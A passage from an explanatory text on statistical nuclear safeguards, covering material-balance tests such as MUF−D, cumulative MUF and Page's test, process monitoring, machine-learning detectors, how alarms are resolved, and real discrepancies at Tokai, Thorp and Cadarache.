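MUF and D both contain the operator's measurement errors, and these cancel in the subtraction. As a result, the variance of MUF − D is σ_D² − σ_MUF², which is smaller than that of D alone. Avenhaus and colleagues give two examples with a loss of 5 kg, a false-alarm probability of 5% and a σ_MUF of 2.9 kg. Their formulas imply these detection probabilities:

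| Test | σ_D = 4.0 kg | σ_D = 7.3 kg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MUF − D, however the diverter divides the loss | 56% | 19% |
| D alone, if false records hide all 5 kg | 35% | 17% |
| MUF alone, if the records are honest | 53% | 53% |

When inspection data are good, MUF − D detects diversion more often than each separate test, even when the diverter does exactly what that test is meant to catch. If the data are poor and the diverter keeps honest records, it does much worse than MUF because it replaces the operator's precise figures with the inspector's imprecise ones. The dividing line between good and poor data is where σ_D² is twice σ_MUF². Above it, MUF − D is more uncertain than MUF itself, and Avenhaus and colleagues show that a pair of separate tests can detect some strategies more often.

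Even so, they prove that MUF − D is the best single test when the inspector looks at one balance period and a diverter who falsifies data changes every item in a class of material by the same amount. Under these conditions, the diverter's best strategy against this test is to rely entirely on false records, and no other test with the same false-alarm probability detects that strategy more often. Inspectors still need the MUF test. If they tested only D, an operator could take any amount of material and leave the loss in MUF, and the probability of an alarm would be no higher than the false-alarm probability.

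The conditions are restrictive, since a diverter who empties four cans out of 200 does not change all 200 equally. Avenhaus and colleagues also discuss practical arguments for and against testing MUF − D. It does not depend on the operator's systematic error, which inspectors may be unable to check and which an operator might exaggerate to get a more lenient test. But operators often test MUF for their own purposes. If inspectors test MUF − D for the same period, their results may conflict with the operator's, and resolving the conflict would take a complicated procedure.

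Three years later, Avenhaus and Leitner (1983), in *Verification of the Near Real Time Accountancy Data*, extended the analysis to a series of balance periods and found that MUF − D was no longer the best test. False records have to be consistent across periods, which gives inspectors more ways to detect falsification. For example, the ending inventory of one period is the beginning inventory of the next. The best test then combines MUF and D with weights that depend on their variances, instead of counting them equally. The statistician J. Jaech had introduced this combination some years earlier as the Z statistic. Avenhaus and Leitner sought the highest overall probability of detection, and they noted that in practice the speed of detection also matters.

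### Planned and achieved detection

The calculations so far assume that a diverter takes the same amount from every falsified item and that measurement errors follow a normal distribution. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions Via Stochastic Simulation* (Gazze, Aghara and colleagues, 2021) describes a computer simulation that the IAEA and three American research institutions used to test both assumptions. The program simulates an inspection many times, using typical numbers of items and measurements and realistic errors, and estimates the detection probability for losses from zero to two significant quantities.

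With the IAEA's usual assumptions, the simulation agreed with the agency's formulas. When the researchers let the amount taken vary between items, the effectiveness of partial-defect measurements became considerably more complicated. This matters because they cover the middle range, where the diverter in the store of 200 cans did best.

They also replaced the normal curve with other models of how an instrument performs, one of them based on real measurements. For that model, they pointed an HM-5 gamma-ray spectrometer at research-reactor fuel elements and removed the fuel plates step by step to see how the readings changed. They fitted curves to the results and compared the detection probabilities with those from the normal model. This part of the study is the most closely tied to practice. The rest compares one model with another, so it can reveal errors in the IAEA's assumptions about sampling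 but can't show how often real inspections would catch a diverter.

Inspectors also normally assume that a diverter takes the whole significant quantity from one stratum, so they plan each stratum separately. In 1980 Avenhaus and colleagues showed why this might be good enough. Suppose that in each of two strata, inspectors have a 10% chance of missing a loss of 8 kg. If a diverter takes 4 kg from each, the chance of missing the loss in each stratum rises to about √0.1, or 32%. The diversion goes undetected only if inspectors miss both losses, and the chance of that is 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10%. Dividing the theft therefore doesn't help the diverter, provided that measurement error is negligible and the number of falsified items is proportional to the amount taken.

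Bevill and colleagues found that taking material from more than one stratum can help the diverter when these conditions don't hold. Their first example is a uranium enrichment plant with cylinders of depleted, natural and enriched uranium. The data are invented but representative of real inspections. A diverter who uses only one stratum can lower the detection probability to 13.2% at best. Taking about a fifth of a significant quantity from the depleted uranium and four-fifths from the enriched uranium lowers it to 11.2%.

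The reason is partly that each enriched cylinder contains only 60 kg of uranium-235, so a diverter must tamper with at least two to take a full significant quantity of 75 kg from that stratum. Four-fifths of a significant quantity is 60 kg, which a diverter can take from one cylinder. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they have only an 8.8% chance of measuring the one that was tampered with.

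Their second example is a store of plutonium in four strata. Considered separately, each stratum has a detection probability of at least 90.8%, which meets the 90% goal. A diverter who divides an 8 kg theft among the strata in the best way found lowers the detection probability to 84.6%, so the chance of escaping rises from about 9% to 15%. The true minimum may be lower still, because the calculation tries only a limited number of divisions. Bevill and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use such results to shift measurements between strata, which might recover some of the lost detection probability without increasing the total work. Annadevula and Aghara (2022), in *Extension of stratum level stochastic model to compute facility level detection probability*, later extended the simulation approach from single strata to whole facilities.

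## How a sequence of balances is tested

If the operator of the invented process line closes a balance monthly instead of yearly, an inspector can notice a missing 8 kg of plutonium within weeks. Near-real-time accountancy means closing balances every few days or weeks and testing them as a sequence. Large reprocessing plants typically close a balance every 10 to 30 days (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015, *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*).

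Operators at Thorp, an English reprocessing plant where a large leak once went unnoticed for months, measured plutonium concentrations too rarely to calculate a full balance even once a week. Between full balances, they estimated the concentration from the solution's density, which gave a rough balance about once a day.

### Twelve tests instead of one

Suppose the line's errors in measuring powder, fuel and waste are independent from month to month, and its stock stays near 64 kg. One month's flow errors then contribute a twelfth of their annual variance, 0.47 kg², and the opening and closing inventories add 0.10 kg² each. The monthly σ_MUF is therefore √(0.68 kg²), or 0.82 kg, about a third of the annual 2.43 kg.

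An inspector who tested each month at 5% would have 12 chances a year of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95^12 = 46%

With weekly tests it would be 93%. To keep the whole year at 5%, the inspector has to lower the monthly false-alarm probability to 1 − 0.95^(1/12), or 0.43%. This raises the monthly threshold from 1.645 to 2.63 standard deviations, or from 1.4 to 2.2 kg. With the yearly false-alarm probability held at 5% in both columns, the chances of an alarm during the year are:

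| How the diverter takes the plutonium | One annual balance | Twelve separate monthly tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 kg in one month | 95% | over 99% |
| 3 kg in one month | 34% | 85% |
| 8 kg in equal parts over the year | 95% | 34% |

Monthly tests are much better at detecting a sudden loss but much worse at detecting a slow one. A thief who takes 8 kg evenly over a year removes 0.67 kg a month, and each test has only a 3.4% chance of detecting that. Twelve balances that were all about 0.67 kg short would be strong evidence if the inspector looked at them together, but each test uses only one month's balance.

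### Adding up the months

The simplest remedy is to test the running total, known as cumulative MUF or CUMUF:

CUMUF after month t = MUF₁ + MUF₂ + … + MUFₜ

Each month's closing inventory is the next month's opening inventory, so the inventories in between cancel when the monthly figures for material unaccounted for (MUF) are added. After 12 months, the running total equals the annual MUF.

*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) proves that this total has a special status. The proof starts with the case where the inspector knows how a diverter will divide a loss between the months. The Neyman–Pearson lemma then gives the best test, a weighted sum of the monthly balances. The weights depend on the expected loss in each month and on Σ, the table of variances and covariances of the balances.

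The inspector does not know the division, so the proof assumes that the diverter chooses the one that is hardest to detect. In that division, the loss in each month is proportional to the sum of that month's row in Σ. On the invented line, this means taking 0.78 kg in the first and last months and 0.64 kg in each of the ten between. The best weights against this strategy are all equal, so the best test uses the sum of all the balances, which is the annual test. For a fixed yearly α, no set of monthly tests can guarantee a higher probability of detecting a given loss than the annual balance does. But the annual test gives no result until December. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* states that an inspector can't have both the most sensitive and the most timely detection.

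A compromise is to test the running total every month. On the invented line, holding the false-alarm probability for the year to 5% requires a limit of about 2.3 standard deviations of the total at each test. The chance of detecting 8 kg taken evenly over the year is then roughly 85%, compared with 95% for the annual balance and 34% for separate monthly tests. The alarm may also come months before December.

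The running total is worse at detecting a sudden loss late in the year. The chance of an alarm is about 90% if somebody takes 3 kg in January but under 20% if they take it in December, because by then the total contains a year of measurement error.

Avenhaus and colleagues calculated how much an extra test lowers the chance of detecting a loss at a model plant with two balance periods. A single test at the end had a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 19.9 kg. Testing the running total after each period reduced this to about 94% if the diverter took equal amounts in both, and 93% if the diverter took everything in the second. Even with 60 balance periods, testing the running total after each one lowered the chance of detection by less than ten percentage points when the loss was divided among the periods in the way hardest to detect.

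### Why successive balances are not independent

Suppose the operator measures January's closing inventory 0.5 kg too low. January's balance then overstates the missing material by 0.5 kg, and February's balance, which opens with the same low figure, understates it by 0.5 kg. Errors in successive balances therefore tend to have opposite signs. On the invented line, the correlation between neighbouring months is about −0.15.

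Systematic errors have the opposite effect. If the operator goes months without recalibrating an instrument, the instrument's error pushes every balance in the same direction. Avenhaus and colleagues modelled a reprocessing plant that handles 10 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes a balance every five working days. Each balance had a standard deviation of 4.0 kg. The correlation was 0.13 between neighbouring balances and 0.41 between balances further apart, which share the calibration error but no inventory.

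These correlations make the 46% above only approximate. Most sequential tests are easier to set up on independent values, so analysts use the earlier balances to predict the next one and test the difference between the actual and predicted values. If January's MUF on the invented line is 1.0 kg, the expected MUF for February is −0.15 kg. If February's MUF is 0.6 kg, the difference is 0.75 kg. Dividing this by its standard deviation of 0.81 kg gives a standardised value of 0.9. When nothing is missing, these values average zero, have a standard deviation of one and are uncorrelated. Specialists call them SITMUF, for standardised, independently transformed MUF.

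The statistician K. B. Stewart had arrived at the same transformation in 1958 while working on a different problem, how best to estimate a period's opening stock. Stewart combined the book figure with the measured figure, giving more weight to the more precise one.

### Page's test

E. S. Page published a test in 1954 for noticing quickly when a production process has drifted. Applied to standardised balances, it uses one running score:

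Pₜ = max(0, Pₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

Here yₜ is the standardised balance for period t, and P starts at zero. The test raises an alarm when P exceeds a limit h.

The inspector chooses both k and h. Subtracting k each time keeps the score near zero when nothing is missing. A given k works best for detecting a lasting shift of 2k, so the usual value of 0.5 suits a loss of about one standard deviation per period. The limit h determines how often false alarms occur. With monthly balances and a k of 0.5, an h of about 3.7 gives one false alarm every 20 years on average.

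In this invented series, somebody starts taking about 0.8 kg a month in month 5:

| Month | y | y − k | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 (alarm) |

The largest monthly value is 1.9, which is below the limit of 2.63 for testing each month separately, so those tests would not raise an alarm. Page's test raises one in the sixth month of the theft, when nearly 5 kg is gone. Because P cannot fall below zero, the apparent gain in month 2 does not offset the later losses, whereas in a running total it would.

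Page's test can continue indefinitely, and almost any test that does so will eventually raise a false alarm. Statisticians therefore use a different measure of false alarms, the average run length, which is the average time until an alarm. Burr and colleagues treat an average of 20 years between false alarms as equivalent to the usual false-alarm probability of 5% a year.

The "power-one" test, whose threshold rises with every balance, is an exception. It can keep the total false-alarm probability at 5% over an unlimited number of balances and is still certain to detect a constant loss eventually.

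Burr and colleagues used simulations to compare Page's test on monthly balances with the annual test. They expressed losses in multiples of the annual σ_MUF, which the table converts to kilograms for the invented line:

| Loss | Annual balance | Page's test, monthly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 kg in one month | 95% | 99% |
| 4 kg in one month | 50% | 96% |
| 8 kg spread evenly from July to the following June | 75% | 79% or 89% |

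In the last row, the theft runs from July to June, so each annual balance contains only half the loss and has a 50% chance of missing it. Both miss it 25% of the time, which leaves a 75% chance of detection. Burr and colleagues give two different figures for Page's test in this case without explaining why. Both are above 75% but below the 95% that the annual balance achieves if the theft fits the calendar year. Running Page's test and the annual test together, with the total false-alarm probability kept at 5% a year, gave an 88% chance of detecting the July-to-June theft. A moving 12-month total reached 95%, but only on the assumption that the inspector knew how long the theft would last.

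### Losses that begin on the first day

The best test depends heavily on when the loss begins. Avenhaus and colleagues simulated 60 successive balances at their model plant, or a year and a half of operation, with no recalibration and a total false-alarm probability of 5%. The probabilities of detection were:

| Loss | Running total | Page's test on raw MUF | Each decorrelated balance separately | Page's test on decorrelated balances | Power-one test |
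| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 kg over periods 11 to 50 | 7% | 9% | 25% | 96% | 89% |
| 50 kg in two blocks of six periods | 7% | 9% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 50 kg over all 60 periods | 9% | 9% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 500 kg over all 60 periods | 90% | 94% | 22% | 26% | 50% |

Page's test on decorrelated balances had a 96% chance of detecting 50 kg taken over 40 periods. If the diverter spread the same amount over all 60, the chance fell to 5%, no better than the false-alarm probability. The difference is due to calibration error. When a theft starts in period 11, the first ten balances show roughly how far the instruments are out, and the later ones depart from that pattern. A constant theft that starts in period 1 looks exactly like a calibration error, so the transformation predicts most of it from earlier balances and subtracts it.

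The running total does not subtract the theft in this way, but it accumulates the calibration error. Its standard deviation over the 60 periods was 154 kg, so a diverter who began on the first day would have to take about 500 kg before the best possible test had a 95% chance of detecting it. No other test could lower that amount, but Avenhaus and colleagues calculated that recalibrating after every balance would reduce the standard deviation to about 21 kg and the detectable loss to about 68 kg, which is still more than eight significant quantities.

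Losses concentrated in a few periods were detected quickly. When these losses began in period 20, the three tests on decorrelated balances raised an alarm in period 22 to 24 on average, within about four working weeks.

No test was best in every case, so the study recommended combining one test on cumulative sums of MUF with one on decorrelated balances. It warned against running every available test at once, because that would produce too many false alarms. Tests on decorrelated balances require accurate knowledge of the variances and covariances, and the study did not determine how well these tests work when those values are wrong.

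Most of these figures come from calculations and simulations, but researchers have also tried the methods on data from a real plant. *Materials Loss-Detection Sensitivities Using Process-Grade Measurements at AGNS BNFP* (Dayem, Hakkila and colleagues, 1982) reports hourly balances closed with ordinary process instruments during test runs at a reprocessing plant in Barnwell, South Carolina. *Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA* (Beedgen, 1988) applied several sequential tests to Barnwell data, including Page's test and the power-one test. Such trials can show whether the methods work with real instruments, but a few test runs are too short to check a false-alarm rate of one in 20 years.

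### Process monitoring

Operators already collect a lot of data that the material balance does not use, such as tank levels, densities, temperatures and flow rates. Process monitoring compares these measurements with the values expected if the plant is running as declared. Each difference is called a residual, and an inspector can test a series of residuals in the same way as a series of balances.

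The level of plutonium solution in an idle tank should not change, so the inspector compares two readings from the same gauge. Most of the gauge's systematic error cancels, which makes even a small removal visible. When solution moves to another tank, the inspector has to compare readings from two different gauges, whose errors do not cancel.

A residual can also come from a model of the process. In the first stage of reprocessing, acid dissolves the spent fuel out of its metal cladding. A diverter could leave some fuel undissolved and recover its plutonium from the discarded pieces of cladding, called hulls. Burr and colleagues describe a model that predicts the plutonium left in the hulls from the acid concentration, the temperature and the time in the dissolver. The inspector could compare the prediction with a neutron measurement of each batch of hulls.

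Monitoring vessels and streams individually can be much more sensitive than testing only the overall material balance. Burr and colleagues simulated a plant with 13 monitored vessels and streams. The daily material balance had a standard deviation of about 0.70 units, mainly because of the large stock inside the plant. The residual for the input alone had a standard deviation of about 0.04 units, so a sudden loss of input material was much easier to see in that residual than in the overall balance.

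More data streams also mean more chances of a false alarm. The simulated system ran Page's test on 14 series, including the overall balance, so its alarm limits had to be high enough to keep the total false-alarm probability at 5% a year. A version that used the largest of the 14 scores did better when the loss was in one place, while a version that used their average did better when the loss was spread over the whole plant. Burr and colleagues caution that adding tank data involves trade-offs. The ordinary material balance can still be the best test if a diverter takes a little from many tanks over a long time.

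Real process data can also show an imbalance when no material is missing. If a flow changes between two recorded readings, the calculated balance for that tank will be briefly wrong. In one simulation, this timing problem alone produced apparent imbalances of up to 2%, and a much larger one when material first began to flow. Inspectors may have to widen the limits to allow for such errors, which makes real losses harder to detect.

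Level and density gauges do not measure plutonium, so a diverter may also be able to evade them by replacing removed solution with a harmless liquid of the same density. Concentrations further along the process might be back to normal before the next monthly measurement. Most process data also come from the operator, and in 2015 Burr and colleagues knew of no established way for international inspectors to authenticate the data. They also noted that nobody was using process monitoring quantitatively to meet detection goals.

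Inspectors could instead install their own instruments. *Combining Inspection and Unattended Monitoring* (Jarman and Smith, 2016) examines systems that would measure all declared flows of material without an inspector present. The agency could use these measurements to calculate its own MUF, rather than correcting the operator's figure with a sample of items. The detection probabilities in the paper's comparison are based on simplified loss scenarios.

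### Machine learning

A neural network might learn the normal behaviour of a plant from its data, without anyone writing a model of each tank. Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (*Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards*, 2021) tried this on three parts of a simulated reprocessing plant, using prediction networks like those that Shoman and Burr examined. They then used a second algorithm, an isolation forest, to look for unusual prediction errors. It repeatedly splits the data at random values and classes a point as abnormal if few splits are needed to separate it from the others.

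Some points look abnormal even in normal data, so the system raised an alarm only if enough of them occurred within a set window, for example 10 in the last 15 readings. Shoman and colleagues chose these settings to give a 5% false-alarm probability and compared the system with Page's test on standardised balances.

The machine-learning system detected losses better than Page's test under ideal conditions. These included 100 simulated operating years of training data, no disturbances in the plant, and sensors calibrated against one another so that they all shared the same systematic error. With sensors calibrated separately, as in current practice, the system did worse than Page's test and very poorly in most scenarios. The networks compare readings from different places, so a mismatch between two sensors can hide the effect of a loss. Calibrating the sensors against one another did little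 to improve Page's test.

The other conditions are also hard to meet. No reprocessing plant has 100 years of records, and with less training data the system became worse at detecting the more difficult losses. After a temporary disturbance, such as a small leak, its predictions did not return to their earlier accuracy, so it would probably need retraining. Several combinations of time window and number of abnormal readings gave the same 5% false-alarm probability, but the probability of detecting the most abrupt loss differed by 23% between them.

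These networks learned only from normal operation. Supervised learning also uses labelled examples of theft. Shoman and Honnold (2022), in *The Power of Priors*, tested it on a simulated uranium enrichment plant with three patterns of loss. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of losses detected, and have a maximum of 1.

| Training data | Score on pattern 1 | Score on pattern 2 | Score on pattern 3 |
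| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern 1 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Pattern 2 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Pattern 3 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Small artificial losses everywhere | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.49 |

A system trained on one pattern recognised that pattern well but almost completely missed the others. This is a serious weakness in safeguards, because the diverter chooses the pattern. Training on small artificial losses at every location made the system much more general, but it recognised each pattern less well than a system trained on that pattern. It also scored only 0.89 on data with no loss, compared with 1.00 for the system trained on pattern 1, which suggests more false alarms.

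Shoman and Honnold caution that F1 scores cannot be compared directly with detection probabilities. An F1 score also depends on how common losses are in the test data, as does the share of alarms that are correct.

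## What happens after an alarm

In its second year, the invented process line closes its balance with a MUF of 5.1 kg of plutonium, above the 5% threshold of 4.0 kg, so the test raises an alarm. At this point the IAEA looks for an ordinary explanation, without accusing anyone. *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a report from a programme of technical assistance to the agency, states that anomalies and discrepancies "normally result from innocent causes".

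### Records, measurements and explanations

The records are the simplest thing to check. The IAEA uses the word "discrepancy" for an inconsistency within the operator's records, or between those records and the state's reports or the inspectors' observations. If a clerk on the line forgot to record a drum of waste containing 1.3 kg, correcting the entry reduces MUF to 3.8 kg, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

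If the records are in order, inspectors can ask for new measurements. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement lets them arrange extra samples, test the plant's laboratory with the agency's own standard samples, and ask for instruments to be recalibrated. In a member state, the agency pays for any extra measurements its inspectors request. A recalibration might show that the scale for incoming powder reads 0.5% too high, which would explain 2 kg of the 5.1 kg.

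Measuring the plutonium again is of limited help. About nine-tenths of the variance in the line's MUF comes from measuring the powder it received and the fuel it finished during the year. By the time of the alarm, the powder has become fuel and much of the fuel has left. The ending inventory is still there, but its measurement error is only 0.33 kg, so even a perfect measurement would almost never bring MUF back below 4.0 kg.

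Waiting for the next balance may not reveal the cause either. If somebody took 5 kg once, the following year's MUF will be close to zero, as it will if this year's 5.1 kg was a chance error. But a continuing loss will show up again, and plutonium stuck in the equipment may show up as an apparent gain when someone cleans it out.

Inspectors depend heavily on the operator's explanation. They check the possible causes of MUF as part of a routine inspection, but they may not run any equipment or give orders to the plant's staff, so they have to ask to see inside a filter or a glove box.

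An unexplained discrepancy may lead the agency to determine that declared material is "unaccountably missing". If the discrepancy involves a significant difference in a material balance, the agency classifies it as a possible anomaly. An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion or that stops the agency from drawing a conclusion about the state. Some anomalies don't involve statistics, such as evidence of tampering with the agency's cameras or seals, or a refusal to let inspectors in.

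All this takes time even when everybody cooperates. The state has 30 days after a physical inventory to report the balance. The agency usually sends its own statement of MUF within 60 days of the end of the month in which it verified the inventory. If the line's operator took the inventory on 1 December, the statement could arrive at the beginning of March, but a well-prepared diverter could turn plutonium oxide into metal components in one to three weeks.

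### Consultation, special inspection and the board

If the information from the state and from routine inspections is not enough, the agency can seek a special inspection, which involves more visits than usual or access to additional places. It must first consult the state. If they disagree about whether inspectors need the extra access, the state can take the question to the IAEA's Board of Governors, and an unsettled dispute can go to arbitration. In an urgent case, the board can demand action without waiting for the dispute to be settled.

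The board also decides whether to report a state to the UN Security Council. Under the model agreement, it may report the state if it concludes that the agency cannot verify that no material was diverted. It does not have to prove that anyone diverted material. But it must consider how much assurance the safeguards measures have provided, and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. The state cannot take the board's finding to arbitration.

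Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the drafters chose this wording because they thought the agency would rarely be able to prove diversion, so they did not want to require proof. They also wanted to protect states from accusations over trivial matters. Carlson, a fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, argues that the board should apply the usual standard in international fact-finding, the balance of probabilities, which requires that diversion be more likely than not.

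A material balance on its own can rarely meet that standard. On the invented line, a MUF of 5.1 kg is about 4.4 times as likely if 8 kg is missing as if nothing is missing. If one balance in 1,000 involved a diversion of 8 kg, the probability of diversion after this result would be about 0.4%. For diversion to be more likely than not, nearly one balance in five would have to involve one.

The clause about being unable to verify can't be applied mechanically either. By Miller's figures, the annual balance at a plant as large as Rokkasho has a 6% chance of revealing the loss of 8 kg, so accountancy alone could never verify that nobody had taken that much. If the clause were read literally and applied only to the balance, the board could report the plant's government every year.

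As of 2022, Carlson counted six states that the agency had reported for non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. In two other cases, South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005–08, the board considered the failures to declare nuclear material or activities very serious but made no finding of non-compliance. Poor training and weak regulation had contributed to the failures in both countries.

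Most states receive a favourable conclusion each year. In June 2026, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 2025. It had found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. A discrepancy can also have milder consequences than a report to the Security Council. For example, the IAEA considers the size and accuracy of a plant's verified MUF, among other factors, when deciding how often to inspect the plant.

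### Three meanings of "false alarm"

People use "false alarm" for three different things, and α measures only one of them, an alarm caused by chance error. In the invented line's test, this happens in one honest year out of 20.

An alarm can also reveal a real discrepancy with an innocent cause. If 5 kg of powder has settled in the line's filters and nobody has declared it, 5 kg is indeed missing from the measured inventory, and the alarm is false only in the sense that nobody diverted the material. In this case, a test with a nominal α of 5% raises an alarm 66% of the time, and one with an α of 1% does so 39% of the time. Inspectors can resolve such an alarm only by finding the plutonium.

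Finally, the error model may be wrong. If the true σ_MUF is larger than the estimate, or an instrument has a bias that the model omits, an honest plant will set off too many alarms. A correct 5% test on an honest plant produces three or more alarms in ten annual balances only about 1% of the time, so a record like that would suggest either a faulty error model or repeated thefts.

Correcting the model after an alarm is risky. If the line's operator argued that σ_MUF was 3.2 kg, the threshold would rise to 5.3 kg and the 5.1 kg discrepancy would no longer trigger an alarm, even though no one had found any plutonium. The operator might well be right, but the evidence should come from a new calibration or another source independent of the balance that caused the alarm.

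### The Tokai fuel plant

The best-known real discrepancy with an innocent cause occurred at the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility in Tokai, Japan. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operator, the Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), noticed that a lot of plutonium powder was sticking to the equipment. PNC and Los Alamos designed a system to measure this hold-up without opening the glove boxes. By 1994, according to Lyman, the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg, or nearly nine significant quantities.

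According to WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), a report by an anti-nuclear campaign group, PNC had expected each of the plant's 17 glove boxes to retain about 1.5 kg, but three of them together held 43 kg. If the total was 70 kg, the other 14 held just under 2 kg each, not far from what PNC had expected.

Chance error cannot plausibly explain a MUF of this size. The Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, put the MUF at a tenth of the plant's annual throughput, which implies a throughput of about 700 kg a year. At the IAEA's 0.5% benchmark for plutonium fuel plants, σ_MUF would be 3.5 kg a year. Even if the plant had run at that rate for six years and every error had been in the same direction, the standard deviation of the total would be only 21 kg.

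It was harder to establish whether *all* the missing plutonium was in the glove boxes. The measuring system had an overall uncertainty of about 15%. If that is one standard deviation, a reading of 69 kg could easily be 10 kg too high, so the agency could not rule out with 95% confidence that a significant quantity had been lost. It wanted PNC to cut open the glove boxes, take out the powder and analyse it, but PNC refused.

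The dispute was not public, because the model agreement restricts what the agency may publish about a plant. The Nuclear Control Institute disclosed it in May 1994. *Japan's missing plutonium*, in The Independent, reported that the institute also asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure. PNC then agreed to shut the plant down and recover the powder. Removing and cleaning out the old glove boxes and installing new ones cost $100 million. In November 1996 PNC announced that MUF was below 10 kg. Kuperman and colleagues point out that this does not mean it was below one significant quantity.

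The agency never accepted that the plutonium was missing. In a press release of 25 May 1994, which a British minister summarised in Parliament (Hansard 1994), it emphasised that the material was under full safeguards and had never been unaccounted for. Officials told reporters that inspectors had verified the residue in April. The agency probably knew where most of the plutonium was, but with an instrument this uncertain, it could not know that the last 8 kg was there too.

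North Korea used the affair against the agency, whose board had found North Korea in non-compliance the year before. In a statement that the IAEA circulated as *Communication Dated 3 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), a North Korean spokesman accused the agency of "double standards" for pursuing a tiny amount of North Korean plutonium while defending Japan's 70 kg. The comparison leaves out that Japan was letting inspectors into the plant, whereas North Korea had refused a special inspection. Still, the accusation was easier to believe because a large discrepancy had stayed unresolved and secret for years.

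### The Tokai reprocessing plant

The 206 kg shortfall at Tokai's reprocessing plant was a shipper–receiver difference, the gap between what a sender says it shipped and what the recipient measures. In this case, the shipped amount was itself an estimate from the reactors. The shortfall was nearly 3% of the plutonium the plant had supposedly processed since 1977.

Much of the problem was in the liquid waste. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency agreed with Japan on random sampling of the waste only in 1996, 19 years after inspections began. In 1998 it told Japan that the agency's results differed from the operator's. Studies between 1997 and 2000, while the plant was shut, improved the operator's methods. The agency explained this publicly in January 2003, and its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said it remained confident that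 nobody had diverted any plutonium.

That month, according to the newspaper Dawn, an official told reporters that 94 kg had probably gone into waste water without being measured. A few months later Japan put the plutonium in liquid waste at 106 kg. This is one and a half significant quantities more than the first estimate, though the categories may not match exactly. Japan also counted the 12 kg in the cladding and attributed 29 kg to radioactive decay, since plutonium-241 turns into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. This left 59 kg unaccounted for.

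The alarm had several causes. The decay was real and predictable, and the operator's waste measurements had errors that the accounts did not allow for. The remaining 59 kg could be measurement error. If 206 kg was 3% of the total, the plant had processed about 7,000 kg, and the IAEA's 1% benchmark for reprocessing would give a standard deviation of about 70 kg. But 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, and being consistent with measurement error does not show that the plutonium was still in the plant.

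### Sellafield and Thorp

In February 2005 an audit of the Sellafield site in England reported a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg. The site's operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), insisted that this did not mean anyone had removed material. Lyman gives the figure for Sellafield as a whole, while Kuperman and colleagues assign it to the site's mixed-oxide fuel plant. The difference matters because neither paper gives a σ_MUF. A MUF of 29.6 kg would be 12 standard deviations on the invented line, but with the σ_MUF of 75 kg implied by Miller's figures for Rokkasho, it would be less than half of one and would not raise an alarm.

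BNFL also said that the statistical methods at Thorp, its large reprocessing plant at Sellafield, were the most advanced in the world. In May it announced that a pipe there had been leaking for about nine months. The leak had released 83.4 cubic metres of dissolved spent fuel, containing about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. The plutonium amounted to almost 24 significant quantities and had leaked at an average of more than 20 kg a month.

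Several safety instruments were faulty, and the first warning came in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, when accountants in BNFL's safeguards department noticed an abnormal shipper–receiver difference. It took another month to confirm the leak. Euratom, the European body that inspected the plant, had access to the operator's accounts and apparently to process data, but Lyman found no indication that its inspectors had noticed anything sooner.

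In 2001 BNFL and Euratom officials described near-real-time accountancy at Thorp as "fully operational". In its own review after the leak, BNFL stated that the accountancy system was not designed to track material in anything close to real time, and recommended a new system that would. Lyman concluded that the earlier claim was a bluff.

The sequential tests may have missed the loss because it happened before the plant measured its incoming plutonium. The broken pipe fed one of the two tanks used for that measurement. Solution that escaped before reaching the tank would not have counted as an input, so even a perfect balance of the rest of the plant would have shown no loss. Only a comparison with the reactors' estimates, which are less precise, could have revealed it. If this explanation is right, the tests did not fail, but the plant's most advanced statistics did not cover the place where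 190 kg went missing.

### Cadarache

Euratom reported in 2002 that its annual check at Cadarache, a French plant that made mixed-oxide fuel, had found an "unacceptable amount" of plutonium unaccounted for. It repeated the finding in 2003. The operator, Cogema, attributed the problem to differences between its own measurements and the inspectors', and to old material with poor records. Euratom accepted this in 2004. Lyman found the second reason puzzling, because old material should have caused trouble well before 2002.

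When the plant closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the glove boxes. By October 2009 the clean-up had recovered 22 kg, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg. The French nuclear safety authority halted the work. Kuperman and colleagues say that the operator had underestimated the hold-up by almost five significant quantities, but 39 minus 8 is 31 kg, just under four significant quantities.

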